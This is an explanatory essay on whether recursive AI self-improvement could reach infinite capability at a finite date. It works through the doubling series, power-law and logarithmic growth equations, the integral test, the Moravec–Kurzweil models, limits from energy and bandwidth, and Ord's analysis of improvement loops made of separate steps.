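# Whether AI self-improvement could reach infinity at a finite date, and what subjective time and physics say about it

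## What does it mean to say that self-improvement reaches infinity at a finite date?

Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help more. Humans may still do most of the work, or none of it. Researchers have modeled this process mathematically since the 1980s. In some of the models, the quantity tracked, usually computing speed or some measure of AI capability, passes every finite level before a fixed date. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity. The date is called the blow-up date, written t*.

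The infinity is a feature of the equations used to model self-improvement, and almost nobody in the debate expects a real computer to become infinitely fast. The infinity still matters, because equations that reach it at a finite date describe growth far more abrupt than ordinary compound growth, and because whatever stops the real process has to do so before that date.

### The doubling series

The argument goes back to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who asked in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) how fast computing would improve once machines did the work of computer scientists. Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, made much the same argument in four lines in a November 1996 message to the Extropians mailing list, *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110* (Yudkowsky, 1996).

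It starts from Moore's law, the observation that computing power doubles about every two years. Those are two years of work by human researchers. Suppose that computers become able to do this research as well as people can, and that a computer running twice as fast does the research twice as fast. Each doubling still takes two years of research, but the researchers get through it in less and less clock time. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers now run at double speed, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on:

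2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 4 years

| Doubling | Clock time it takes | Time then left before year 4 | Speed reached (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 years | 2 years | 2 |
| 2 | 1 year | 1 year | 4 |
| 3 | 6 months | 6 months | 8 |
| 4 | 3 months | 3 months | 16 |
| 10 | 34 hours | 34 hours | 1,024 |
| 20 | 2 minutes | 2 minutes | about 1 million |
| 30 | 0.12 seconds | 0.12 seconds | about 1 billion |

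The two middle columns are identical because, when a doubling ends, the time left before year 4 equals the length of that doubling. The next doubling takes half of the remaining time and leaves the other half for all the later ones. Every doubling therefore ends before year 4 and leaves time for another, which is why the sum stops at four.

In the model, "reaching infinity" at year 4 means that for any speed, however large, there is a moment before year 4 when the computers run faster. There is no last doubling, and the model doesn't define a speed at year 4 or later.

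The arithmetic is correct, but it rests on the disputable assumption that every doubling takes the same amount of research. Yudkowsky's four lines were a reply to the economist Robin Hanson, who had objected that getting smarter might become harder so quickly that smarter beings would take longer over each step. Yudkowsky answered that no such difficulty could hold the process back, since "all you need is recursive Moore's Law". This does not really answer the objection. Suppose that each doubling takes 1.5 times as much research as the one before. The doublings then take 2 years, 1.5 years, 1.125 years and so on, which add up to 8 years, so there is still a finite date, but it comes later. If each doubling takes twice as much research as the one before, the researchers' extra speed only offsets the extra work, so every doubling takes two years and there is no finite date. With three times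 as much, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 years, and progress slows down. Whether there is a finite date therefore depends on how fast research gets harder, which is a question of fact. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, observes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) that Moore's law has in practice needed ever more labour and capital to keep it going.

Solomonoff's own model was more elaborate than the series. He assumed that the cost of computing halved every four years, and that someone spent a fixed sum each year on machines able to do computer science. Write c for the size of the research community, human and artificial together, with c = 1 at the start. Write x for the computing power that a dollar buys, and R for the yearly spending. Then

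dc/dt = Rx and d(ln x)/dt = Ac

In the left-hand equation, the community grows each year by the number of researchers that year's money buys. In the right-hand equation, computing gets cheaper in proportion to the number of researchers working on it, with the constant A set so that a community of size 1 would double x every four years. Together they give dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R. Because of the squared term, a community ten times as large grows roughly a hundred times as fast, once it is big enough for that term to dominate.

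For any positive level of spending, c goes to infinity at a finite time. If a year's budget, at the starting price, buys machines equal to the whole human community, Solomonoff puts the date about four and a half years away. A tenth of that budget gives about 11 years, and a hundredth about 21 and a half, so cutting spending a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long. Solomonoff doubted the result. He wrote that infinities of this kind in science usually mean that the equations are breaking down, and he singled out the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper exponentially as the weak point. For the 11-year case, he instead forecast a research community at least 100 times as large.

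### Linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth

The doubling series is an example of hyperbolic growth, which is easiest to understand when compared with the two more familiar kinds of growth. In the table below, all three quantities start at 1 and reach 2 after two years.

| Year | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.41 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.83 | 4 |
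| 3.5 | 2.75 | 3.36 | 8 |
| 3.9 | 2.95 | 3.86 | 40 |
| 3.99 | 2.995 | 3.99 | 400 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | no value |

Linear growth adds the same amount every year, here 0.5. Exponential growth adds the same percentage every year, here about 41 per cent. In hyperbolic growth the percentage rises as the quantity rises. Here the growth rate is 25 per cent a year when the quantity is 1, 50 per cent when it is 2 and 100 per cent when it is 4. The formula for the hyperbolic curve is 4/(4 − t), where t is the time in years, and the curve passes through every doubling in the earlier table.

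Linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth differ in how long each doubling takes. Suppose the first doubling takes 2 years. Under linear growth, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, so the next two take 4 and 8 years. Under exponential growth, every doubling takes 2 years. Under hyperbolic growth of this kind, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the next two take 1 year and 6 months. All three quantities eventually pass any finite level. The linear one reaches a billion times its starting value after about two billion years, the exponential one after about 60 years, and the hyperbolic one about an eighth of a second before the end of year 4.

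The difference is hard to see in early figures. The hyperbolic quantity is the smallest of the three after one year and equal to the others after two. Someone with two years of somewhat noisy measurements could easily pick the wrong curve.

Ord places all three in one family of equations, dA/dt = kA^r, which recent writers on self-improvement have borrowed from economics. A is the capability of the AI systems, k is a constant, and r is the returns exponent, which measures how strongly capability feeds back into its own growth. Growth is linear when r = 0, exponential when r = 1, and hyperbolic, with a blow-up date, when r is above 1. The example in the table has r = 2, the same square as in Solomonoff's equation. Ord uses "singular growth" for any growth that has a blow-up date, whether or not the curve is a hyperbola, and "super-exponential growth" for any growth that eventually overtakes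 every exponential. Some super-exponential curves never blow up, though stating exactly which ones takes some mathematics.

### Other meanings of "singularity"

In *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2010), Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, counted nine meanings of "technological singularity", only one of which is infinite progress in finite time. He groups most of the literature under three others: accelerating change, a limit to prediction, and an intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence.

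The idea of an intelligence explosion comes from the British statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and this feedback loop would leave human intelligence "far behind". Good's argument includes no date, and it would still hold if the machines levelled off at some high but finite ability.

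Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, uses "singularity" to mean a limit to what people can foresee. His *Technological Singularity* (1993) describes it as "a point where our old models must be discarded". Vinge calls the runaway he has in mind "exponential". Taken literally, exponential growth does not reach infinity at any finite date. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who did most to popularise the word, uses it to mean a rupture in human history brought on by steadily accelerating technology. In the model in the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005), the world's knowledge grows as a double exponential, a curve whose exponent itself grows exponentially. Such a curve grows faster than an exponential but is still finite at every date.

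Some meanings of "singularity" do not require growth to accelerate. In one model that Sandberg describes, human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises in a straight line from a very low start. For a long time people notice little, because they are poor at telling one subhuman level from another. When machines then pass through the narrow human range, the change would look sudden, even though the rate of progress had stayed the same. In another usage, the singularity is the midpoint of an S-shaped curve, where growth begins to slow.

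Writers easily slip between these meanings, sometimes within their own work. On 16 November 1996 Yudkowsky used "singularity" for the infinite sum. Two days later, the theme of a message announcing the essay *Staring Into the Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1996) was the "utter incomprehensibility" of beings smarter than humans, which is much closer to Vinge's meaning. Sandberg complains that the shared word has led critics to assume that every technological singularity involves a mathematical one, and so to dismiss the whole subject as unphysical. The opposite mistake is to treat evidence that AI is becoming hard to predict, or is overtaking people, as evidence for a blow-up date. By itself, it supports only Vinge's or Good's idea.

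### Who expects a literal infinity

Ord is "not sure whether anyone working in this field believes this will actually happen", and Sandberg writes that few people, if any, think infinite progress is plausible. Sandberg names one possible exception, the physicist Frank Tipler. In Tipler's Omega Point theory, a collapsing universe reaches infinite information at its final moment.

The people who worked on the equations mostly did not endorse the infinity. The roboticist Hans Moravec extended Solomonoff's argument in 1999 and 2003. By Ord's account, he studied how quickly machines must speed up for the model to reach infinity, which one can work out without believing that it will happen. Kurzweil also derived hyperbolic formulas but rejected them. According to *singularity as phase transition* (2011), a blog post on the mathematics of such models, he did so because a world with finite matter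 and energy cannot hold infinite knowledge. According to the same post, Vinge never took up the mathematical sense of "singularity", and Yudkowsky, who had written in 1996 that "everything goes to infinity", later reacted with incredulity when someone raised the idea after a talk. Ord doubts the infinity too, and in an interview that Wiblin (2026) recorded in July, he said that self-improvement will probably not set off an intelligence explosion of any kind.

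A hyperbolic model may still be useful even though nobody accepts its prediction of infinity at a finite date. Ord compares it with an exponential, which often describes the early part of a process very well, such as the growth of a bacterial population, even though the process later levels off. A hyperbola might fit for only a short time and still cover an enormous range of capability, since in the doubling series the climb from a thousandfold to a millionfold speed-up takes about a day and a half. Sandberg similarly complains that economists tend to choose equations that rule out explosive growth. He sees no good reason to demand that a simplified model hold for all time. If it fits for a while, the blow-up date marks a time before which some neglected factor must take over.

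The date would look different from within the process. Yudkowsky's version had computing power doubling every two *subjective* years. Subjective time is counted in a mind's own steps of thought, so a mind running at twice human speed has two subjective years in each calendar year. Every doubling in the series takes two subjective years however fast the researchers run, so infinitely many doublings take infinitely many subjective years, although a human watching from outside counts only four calendar years.

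Another way to count, taken from physics, is by the number of irreversible operations. A computing step is irreversible if its input cannot be recovered from its output, as when a bit of memory is erased. At a given temperature, erasing a bit releases at least a fixed, very small amount of heat, so infinitely many erasures would need an unlimited supply of energy.

This raises two questions. Does the feedback from AI to better AI have the form that produces a blow-up date? If it did, what would that date mean for the minds inside the process and for the physics of the machines they run on?

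## Which growth equations reach infinity at a finite date?

A growth equation reaches infinity at a finite date if growth speeds up steeply enough as capability rises. In the family dA/dt = kA^r, this happens whenever the returns exponent r is above 1. Outside that family, the dividing line is harder to find, and for a very long time some equations that never reach infinity stay ahead of others that do.

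### Solving the power-law equation

In dA/dt = kA^r, the left-hand side is the speed at which capability A rises. Dividing both sides by A^r and multiplying by dt puts everything that involves A on one side:

A^(−r) dA = k dt

Adding up each side from the start, where the level is A0, to time t gives, for any r except 1,

[A^(1−r) − A0^(1−r)] / (1 − r) = kt

and therefore

A(t) = [A0^(1−r) + (1 − r)kt]^(1/(1−r))

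The outcome depends on the sign of 1 − r.

If r is below 1, the bracket grows steadily and is finite at every date. Capability eventually grows roughly as t^(1/(1−r)), which is t² for r = 0.5 and t^1000 for r = 0.999. Every growing exponential eventually exceeds even t^1000.

If r = 1, the formula requires dividing by zero, so this case needs its own solution. The equation becomes dA/A = k dt, and integrating both sides gives ln A − ln A0 = kt, where ln is the natural logarithm. So A grows exponentially, as A(t) = A0e^(kt), which is also finite at every date.

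If r is above 1, the bracket starts at A0^(1−r) and shrinks by (r − 1)k each year. The outer power is now negative, so A equals 1 divided by a positive power of a shrinking number. When that number reaches zero, A is infinite. This happens at

t* = 1 / [(r − 1)kA0^(r−1)]

The term kA0^(r−1) is the initial percentage growth rate. If capability initially grows at 25 per cent a year, as in the earlier hyperbolic example, t* is four years divided by r − 1. That gives 40 years for r = 1.1, 8 years for r = 1.5 and 4 years for r = 2. The table shows how many years each curve takes to reach various multiples of its starting level, with k = 0.25 and A0 = 1.

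| r | 2 times | 10 times | 1,000 times | 1 million times | 1 billion times | Infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.3 | 17 | 245 | 7,992 | about 253,000 | never |
| 1 | 2.8 | 9.2 | 27.6 | 55.3 | 82.9 | never |
| 1.1 | 2.7 | 8.2 | 20.0 | 30.0 | 35.0 | 40 |
| 1.5 | 2.3 | 5.5 | 7.7 | 7.99 | 7.9997 | 8 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 3.6 | 3.996 | 3.999996 | 3.999999996 | 4 |

Each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. The factor is one half for r = 2, about 0.71 for r = 1.5 and about 0.93 for r = 1.1. With r = 1.1, the tenth doubling still takes 1.4 years, and growing from a thousandfold to a billionfold takes 15 years. A blow-up date therefore doesn't have to mean a sudden jump. It can also be very hard to detect early, because the curves for r = 1 and r = 1.1 complete their first doubling within about five weeks of each other.

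An exponent above 1 can arise from several feedbacks that would each be too weak alone. Ord gives an example based on a 1995 growth model by the economist Charles Jones:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

Here L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers who work at the same time partly duplicate one another. The positive number β reflects ideas getting harder to find. With a fixed number of researchers, the exponent on A is 1 − β, which is below 1, so growth is slower than exponential. If the researchers are AI systems and A measures how efficiently they run, a fixed stock of computers C supports L = CA researchers, and the exponent on A rises to 1 + λ − β. This is above 1 if λ is larger than β, which has to be measured. Sandberg describes an economic model in which accumulated knowledge and capital together produce a blow-up date, even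 with a constant population, although neither would do so alone.

### The integral test

There is no strong reason for the feedback to follow an exact power of A. Ord therefore replaces kA^r with an arbitrary function f(A), so that dA/dt = f(A). When capability is rising at speed f(A), a small gain dA takes a time dA/f(A). Adding up these times over the whole climb, from A0 to infinity, gives the blow-up date:

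t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from A0 to infinity

Capability passes every finite level before t* if the integral is finite, and there is no blow-up date if it is infinite. The test also requires f(A) to be positive at every level on the way up, since otherwise capability stops rising. For f(A) = kA^r with r > 1, the integral gives the earlier formula for t*. For f(A) = kA, the integral is infinite because every doubling takes the same time and reaching infinity would take infinitely many doublings.

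The test covers growth all the way to infinity, so growth over a finite range cannot determine the result. Slow growth over some range only delays the date if growth stays positive and later becomes steep enough, while steep growth does not guarantee a finite date if the feedback weakens at higher levels. Ord concludes that measurements over a finite range can neither confirm nor rule out a blow-up date without strong assumptions about the form of f. Small changes to f, such as an added constant or slight random variation, usually don't affect the result unless they stop growth.

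A rising growth rate is not enough to reach infinity at a finite date either. Suppose capability grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after. Ord points out that if the pattern continues, capability follows e^(0.05t²), with t in months. This grows faster than any exponential in the long run, but it is finite at every date.

### Borderline equations

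The boundary lies between f(A) = A, which has no blow-up date, and f(A) = A^r, which has one for any r above 1. The function A log A also lies between these two, because a logarithm eventually grows more slowly than any positive power.

Substituting u = ln A makes these cases easy to solve. Since du/dt = (dA/dt)/A, the equation dA/dt = A ln A becomes du/dt = u. The logarithm of capability therefore grows exponentially from its starting value u0, and capability itself follows a double exponential, A = exp(u0e^t), which has no blow-up date.

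With dA/dt = A(ln A)², the same substitution, u = ln A, gives du/dt = u². This is the power-law equation with r = 2, so u becomes infinite at t = 1/u0, and so does A. With dA/dt = A(ln A)^q, then, A reaches infinity at a finite date if q is above 1 but not if q is 1 or less, which is the same threshold as for r in A^r. The pattern repeats with each further nested logarithm. A growth rate of A ln A ln(ln A) gives a triple exponential, which stays finite at every date, but if the last factor is squared, A reaches infinity at a finite date.

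The three curves in the next table start at 1 and initially grow at 25 per cent a year, like the power laws. The formulas use 1 + ln A because the logarithm of 1 is zero. Times are in years.

| dA/dt | 10 times | 1,000 times | 1 million times | 1 billion times | Infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25A(1 + ln A) | 4.8 | 8.3 | 10.8 | 12.3 | never |
| 0.25A(1 + ln A)² | 2.8 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 | 4 |
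| 0.25A^1.1 | 8.2 | 20.0 | 30.0 | 35.0 | 40 |

The double exponential never reaches infinity, but it multiplies capability by a billion in 12 years, while A^1.1, which does reach infinity at a finite date, takes 35. When the two are compared at the same capability level, A^1.1 grows faster only above about 5 × 10^15 times the starting value. The double exponential is therefore the more worrying of the two for anyone concerned with the first billionfold increase.

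The curve for A(1 + ln A)² has the same blow-up date as the power law with r = 2, but its growth is more spread out. It reaches a thousand times its starting level six months before that date, while the power law does so a day and a half before. Ord notes that logarithmic curves like this one outgrow every hyperbola but are less explosive at the end. The curve for dA/dt = e^A lags behind every hyperbola until the last moment, yet it also reaches infinity at a finite date.

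In continuous equations like these, growth that is faster than exponential but doesn't reach infinity at a finite date requires a rather special f. Ord would regard such growth as little more than a curiosity if it weren't the normal case when improvement comes in separate steps.

### Moravec and Kurzweil on knowledge and computing power

Much of this territory first came up in a disagreement between Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil about how knowledge turns into computing power. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, wrote W for the world's knowledge and V for the speed of computers. He assumed that each addition to knowledge multiplies speed by a constant factor:

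V = exp(W)

If a constant number of humans add to knowledge at a steady pace, then dW/dt = 1 and V = e^t, which is an ordinary Moore's law. If computers do all the work, and knowledge grows in proportion to their speed, then dW/dt = V, so dV/dt = V × dW/dt = V², the power law with r = 2. The solution is V = −1/t, where t = 0 is the date speed becomes infinite. Speed is 1 at t = −1, 10 at t = −0.1 and 100 at t = −0.01.

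Moravec thought it more realistic to assume that humans keep working while computers gradually overtake them. This assumption gives dW/dt = 1 + V, with the solution V = 1/(e^(−t) − 1). V still reaches infinity at a finite date, t = 0, but well before then the human contribution dominates and the curve looks like Moore's law.

Moravec considered V = exp(W) "surely too optimistic". Much new knowledge makes older knowledge obsolete, and searching a larger stock of knowledge takes more computing, although advances such as a faster sorting algorithm, a simpler processor design and a better type of circuit may well multiply one another's effects. He therefore tried weaker links, such as V = exp(√W), and found that speed still reached infinity at a finite date. With that link, the speed equation becomes dV/dt = V²/(2 ln V), and dividing V² by a logarithm slows growth far too little to make the integral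 test give an infinite result. He got exponential growth only when he reduced the link to V = W.

He then tried V = W², reasoning that knowledge might raise both the power of each computer and the number of computers. With humans still contributing, this gives W = tan(t), which reaches infinity at t = π/2. A finite date had to first appear somewhere between V = W and V = W², but he could not solve the equations in between.

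Four years later he could. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, wrote the exponent as (n+1)/n and solved dx/dt = x^((n+1)/n), starting from x = 1:

x(t) = (n/(n − t))^n

The blow-up date is t = n. Exponents of 1.1, 1.5 and 2 correspond to n = 10, 2 and 1. These dates are a quarter of those in the first table because Moravec used k = 1 instead of 0.25. As the exponent falls towards 1, n grows and the blow-up comes later, but the date stays finite until the exponent reaches 1, where the formula becomes e^t. Moravec also considered the logarithmic cases, and wondered about a function with infinitely many logarithmic factors, "only infinitesimally away from triggering a singularity".

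Kurzweil (2001), in *the Law of Accelerating Returns*, started from a weaker link, V = c₁W, in which each addition to knowledge adds a fixed amount of speed. With knowledge growing in proportion to speed, the result is a plain exponential. Kurzweil's data appeared to show something faster. Across 49 calculators and computers, speed per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by about 2000. To match this, he added a budget for computing that grows exponentially by itself, so that

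dW/dt = c e^(at) W

where c and a are constants. The growth rate of knowledge now rises exponentially, which makes knowledge a double exponential.

These three doubling times are so coarse that they fit a hyperbola almost as well as a double exponential. On a hyperbola, the doubling time falls in a straight line to zero at the blow-up date. A line from three years in 1930, the middle of Kurzweil's earliest period, to one year in 2000 passes through 2.2 years in 1958, where Kurzweil has 2. That line reaches zero in 2035, which would be the blow-up date.

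Sandberg asks why the computing budget should grow at a fixed rate when knowledge presumably makes the economy richer. He argues that any positive feedback from knowledge to the budget would restore the blow-up date. This is right if the budget grows as any positive power of W, however small, because the exponent on W in the growth equation then exceeds 1. But the claim is slightly too general, because a budget that grew only with the logarithm of W would give a growth term of W ln W, and W would not reach infinity at a finite date.

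Moravec and Kurzweil agreed on more than their equations suggest. Kurzweil conceded that independent innovations multiply one another's effects, and called the linear link a conservative assumption. Their models differ in how much computation it takes to double the speed of computers. In Moravec's 1999 model, every doubling takes the same amount, as in Yudkowsky's doubling series. In Kurzweil's basic model, each doubling takes twice as much as the one before, which is just enough to prevent growth from reaching infinity at a finite date. Neither measured how fast the computation needed per doubling rises.

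In a later discussion with Moravec and Vinge, which Sandberg quotes, Kurzweil said that an exponent above 1 was "difficult to justify on theoretical grounds". He preferred to multiply knowledge by a logarithmic term. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to Kurzweil's book, contains the resulting equation:

dW/dt = W + W ln W = W(1 + ln W)

This is the borderline case that yields a double exponential. Kurzweil justifies the logarithm with an argument about networks. If the internet doubles in size, it becomes more valuable to each user, but not twice as valuable. He assumes the value to each user grows as ln n, where n is the number of users, so the total value grows as n ln n.

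Kurzweil's argument is weak as it stands, because it concerns what a network is worth to its users and he does not explain why knowledge should accumulate at the same rate. Ord derived the same equation more directly. If A is the number of AI researchers, and each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of A because they learn a little from one another, then dA/dt = kA ln A. But both versions need the logarithm to be almost exactly right. If each researcher's contribution rose with even the hundredth root of A, the exponent would be 1.01 and A would reach infinity at a finite date. If ideas also became harder to find, growth could be slower than exponential.

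Kurzweil's other reason is that a finite world cannot hold infinite knowledge. In the long run this rules out the double exponential as well as the curve that reaches infinity, because both outgrow any finite store of matter and energy. The double exponential in the table above passes 10^60 times its starting level before year 20. The finite world is therefore no reason to think the double exponential fits better before those limits are reached.

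### Damping terms and caps on energy or bandwidth

Some additions to an equation remove the blow-up date, and others only postpone it. The simplest remedy is a damping term that starts out negligible and eventually catches up with growth. Take the power law with r = 2 and add a ceiling at a million times the starting level:

dA/dt = 0.25A²(1 − A/1,000,000)

When capability has grown a thousandfold, the damping reduces growth by only 0.1 per cent, so the curve is almost indistinguishable from the original hyperbola. Capability levels off near a millionfold. Ord suggests that the damping might come from a system approaching the best possible design, or from problems caused by its own size and complexity, which could stop growth much earlier.

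A damping term that grows too slowly does not work. Sandberg reviews an equation for the growth of cities in which output rises faster than population, while upkeep rises in proportion to it. Put into the terms used here, an example would be

dA/dt = 0.25A² − 0.1A

Starting from 1, this reaches infinity after 5.1 years instead of 4. As A rises, upkeep takes a shrinking share of the gains. Upkeep prevents the blow-up only if it exceeds growth at the start, in which case the quantity shrinks. The researchers who proposed the city equation expected a real city to run short of resources and collapse before that date, unless new innovations relaxed the limits. These innovations would have to arrive at ever shorter intervals.

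Limits on energy and bandwidth act on the inputs to improvement. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, set out to derive conditions under which such limits rule out a blow-up date. In the notation used here, their main inequality is

dA/dt ≤ Φ(A) × φ(t)

The function φ(t) is the rate at which the machines can do work that contributes to improvement. It is the lowest of three ceilings, set by electrical power, the bandwidth for moving data in and out, and memory bandwidth. The power ceiling comes from Landauer's bound, the minimum heat released by erasing one bit, which limits how many bits a facility can erase per second. The function Φ(A) describes how much more improvement the same work yields as capability rises.

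Jafari and colleagues prove that there is no blow-up date if two conditions hold. First, the total of φ over every finite period must be finite, which is true of any facility with capped power. Second, the integral of 1/Φ(A) up to infinity must be infinite, which is the integral test again. Dividing the inequality by Φ(A) and integrating both sides over time shows that capability could reach infinity only if the total of φ were infinite, which the first condition rules out over any finite period.

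A cap on power or bandwidth therefore does not by itself rule out infinity at a finite date. Suppose growth is proportional to A², with one factor of A coming from more computing work and the other from better use of each unit of work. Capping the work leaves dA/dt proportional to A, so A grows exponentially and stays finite at every date. If both factors come from better use, growth stays proportional to A² despite the cap, and A still reaches infinity at a finite date. Under a fixed power supply, the outcome depends on whether improvement per joule can keep rising steeply as A grows.

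Even if the cap is not fixed and power grows exponentially forever, there is no blow-up date as long as Φ(A) rises no faster than in proportion to A. Kurzweil's 2001 model, which multiplies an exponentially growing budget by W, is an example.

These results are sound, standard comparison arguments from differential equations. They are useful because they need only an upper limit on growth, not the exact equation. Other parts of the framework are less reliable. A companion theorem states that capability blows up if, above some threshold, it grows at least as fast as a power of A with an exponent greater than 1. But the theorem doesn't ensure that a system starting below the threshold ever reaches it, and for such a system the formula for the latest possible blow-up date gives a negative number.

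Jafari and colleagues also link energy to capability inconsistently. They define a constant as the maximum gain in capability per bit erased. If such a maximum existed, a power cap would limit capability to linear growth, however strong the feedback. But their inequality multiplies this maximum by Φ(A), so the gain per bit can rise without limit.

In one case study, capital reaches infinity at a finite date, and the paper concludes that capability stays finite if its own feedback exponent is 1 or less. The theorem behind this conclusion assumes that the inputs remain bounded, but here they do not. In the case study's preceding step, the inputs add up to an infinite total by that date, which would make capability infinite too.

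The most serious problem is that the measure of capability has a maximum. Jafari and colleagues score a system by how far its errors on a set of benchmarks have fallen towards a minimum that no system can beat. The score reaches its maximum when the errors reach that minimum. It cannot go to infinity however fast the system improves, so the theorems about blow-up do not apply to it.

Their proposed test for runaway growth has a related flaw. It estimates the percentage by which the speed of improvement rises when capability rises by 1 per cent, and treats a figure above 1 as evidence of runaway feedback. Adding a constant to every score changes this figure, although they state that it does not. Suppose A grows exponentially, at a speed equal to A, so that the correct figure is 1. Now add 1 to every score and call the result B. B grows at speed B − 1, so when B = 2 the figure is 2, and ordinary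 exponential growth would look like runaway growth. The framework clearly explains what a power cap can and cannot do, but it cannot yet be used, as they hope, to certify from benchmark scores that a real system is safe from blow-up. They also omit, for brevity, most of the detail on control methods and on robustness to error.

The speed of improvement can also be limited directly. Ord notes that a maximum absolute speed would turn the curve into a straight line, and a maximum percentage growth rate would turn it into an exponential. He finds it particularly likely that such a limit would come from a minimum generation time, the clock time needed for one cycle of improvement. The equations above have no such minimum because they treat improvement as continuous.

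## Can an improvement loop made of separate steps get there?

A loop made of separate steps can reach infinity at a finite date, but only if the steps shorten quickly enough for infinitely many of them to fit into a finite time. In practice, AI improves in rounds. Developers find a better method, train a model with it, test the model and put it to work, and only then can the new model help with the next round. In the equations in the previous section, by contrast, every gain speeds up growth immediately. Ord argues that improving in rounds makes a blow-up date much harder to reach than it is in those continuous equations.

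The howl of microphone feedback also builds up in rounds. If the microphone is 30 metres from the loudspeaker, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to return, so the volume climbs in steps of that length. Listeners often don't notice such short steps, and a continuous equation describes the howl well enough. A round of AI development, by contrast, can take months or years.

### Rounds of fixed length

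Suppose that a round starting at capability A adds an amount f(A):

capability after the round = A + f(A)

In a continuous equation, f(A) = A² takes A to infinity at a finite date. If improvement instead happens in rounds, each adding A² to A, then A goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806, 3,263,442 and, after the sixth round, about 10^13. Once A is large, each round roughly squares it, so the number of digits roughly doubles. This growth is double exponential, but it has no blow-up date. If a round takes three months, for example, only 40 rounds fit into ten years, and each adds a finite amount, so A is still finite at the end.

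Capability stays finite at every date even with a steeper f. With f(A) = e^A, for example, it becomes a tower of exponentials that gains one level per round. The same is true if the rounds vary in length, as long as none can be shorter than some minimum, because growth is then no faster than in a loop where every round takes exactly that minimum.

So if every round takes the same amount of time, any f that rises faster than in proportion to A makes A grow super-exponentially, but A is still finite at every finite date. In the continuous case, only the borderline functions give this kind of growth.

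### Rounds that get shorter

Write T_n for the generation time of the nth round, that is, the clock time it takes. Ord borrowed the term from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. Ord's theorem is that capability passes every finite level before a fixed date exactly when two conditions hold:

- The generation times T_1 + T_2 + T_3 + … add up to a finite total. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes divide a journey into infinitely many ever-shorter stages.
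- The gains in capability add up to infinity.

These conditions are enough. Because the gains have no finite total, capability will pass any given level after a finite number of rounds. Those rounds end before the sum of all the generation times, since the later rounds also take some time. Capability therefore passes every level before that sum, which is the blow-up date.

Both conditions are also necessary. If the generation times have no finite total, only finitely many rounds can finish before any given date, and they add only a finite amount. If the gains have a finite total, capability can never exceed its starting level plus that total.

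The doubling series meets both conditions, because its rounds take four years in total and its gains grow without limit. Doing very well on one condition does not make up for failing the other. Ord illustrates this with two loops, whose times are given here in months.

In the explosive loop, the nth round takes 1/n months and multiplies capability by 2^A. The total time, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, grows very slowly, and the first million rounds take 14.4 months. But the sum has no finite limit, so there is no blow-up date. In the sluggish loop, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 months and adds only 1/n to capability. All the rounds together take about 100.6 months, and the total gain grows without limit, so capability reaches infinity at that date.

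Ord concludes that the tiny difference in how the rounds shorten outweighs the enormous difference in gains. That is true for whether a blow-up date exists, but the difference in gains would matter more to anyone living through the two processes. Starting from 1, the explosive loop reaches 2,048 in less than two months, and its next round produces a number with 620 digits. The sluggish loop has added only about 230 to its starting level ten months before its blow-up date, and it passes 1,000 a little over three hours before that date.

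A loop can have a shrinking doubling time without meeting the Zeno condition. In the f(A) = A² loop with three-month rounds, capability doubles about 5.4 times in the round from 42 to 1,806, so the average doubling takes about 17 days. In the next round it takes about 8 days, and in the one after that about 4. The doubling time tends to zero because each round contains more doublings, but every round still lasts three months. In the original doubling series, each doubling was a separate round, so a shorter doubling time did mean a shorter generation time. The two cases can look alike on a chart of capability over time.

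Ord says that singular growth depends almost entirely on shortening the rounds and hardly at all on what each round adds. But in a real loop the gains may be what shortens the rounds, in which case their size determines whether there is a blow-up date. Suppose every round requires the same amount of work, so that its duration is inversely proportional to the speed of the machines doing it. If speed rises by a fixed amount per round, the durations shrink like 1/n, and the total time grows without limit. If speed rises like n², the durations shrink like 1/n², and the total time is finite. Moravec found the same dividing line between linear and quadratic gains.

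### How long real loops take

The loops that could improve AI take very different amounts of time to complete. The table combines examples from Ord with estimates from *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI.

| What the loop improves | Approximate time for one round |
|---|---|
| Scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions) | seconds |
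| Fine-tuning and other changes made after the main training run | days to months |
| Pretraining (the main training run) | about 3 months |
| Chip technology | many months, to adapt factories and produce a stock of new chips |
| Number of chip factories | years |
| Lithography (the machines that print circuits onto chips) | decades for a successor to today's method |

The pretraining figure covers only the training run. As of early 2025, successive frontier models were one to two years apart, because developers spent most of that time finding improvements worth including in a new run.

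Ord expects the shortest loops to run out of improvements quickly. An agent that keeps redesigning its own scaffold may get somewhat better, but the model inside stays the same. The longer loops could become much shorter, but each probably has steps that take some minimum time.

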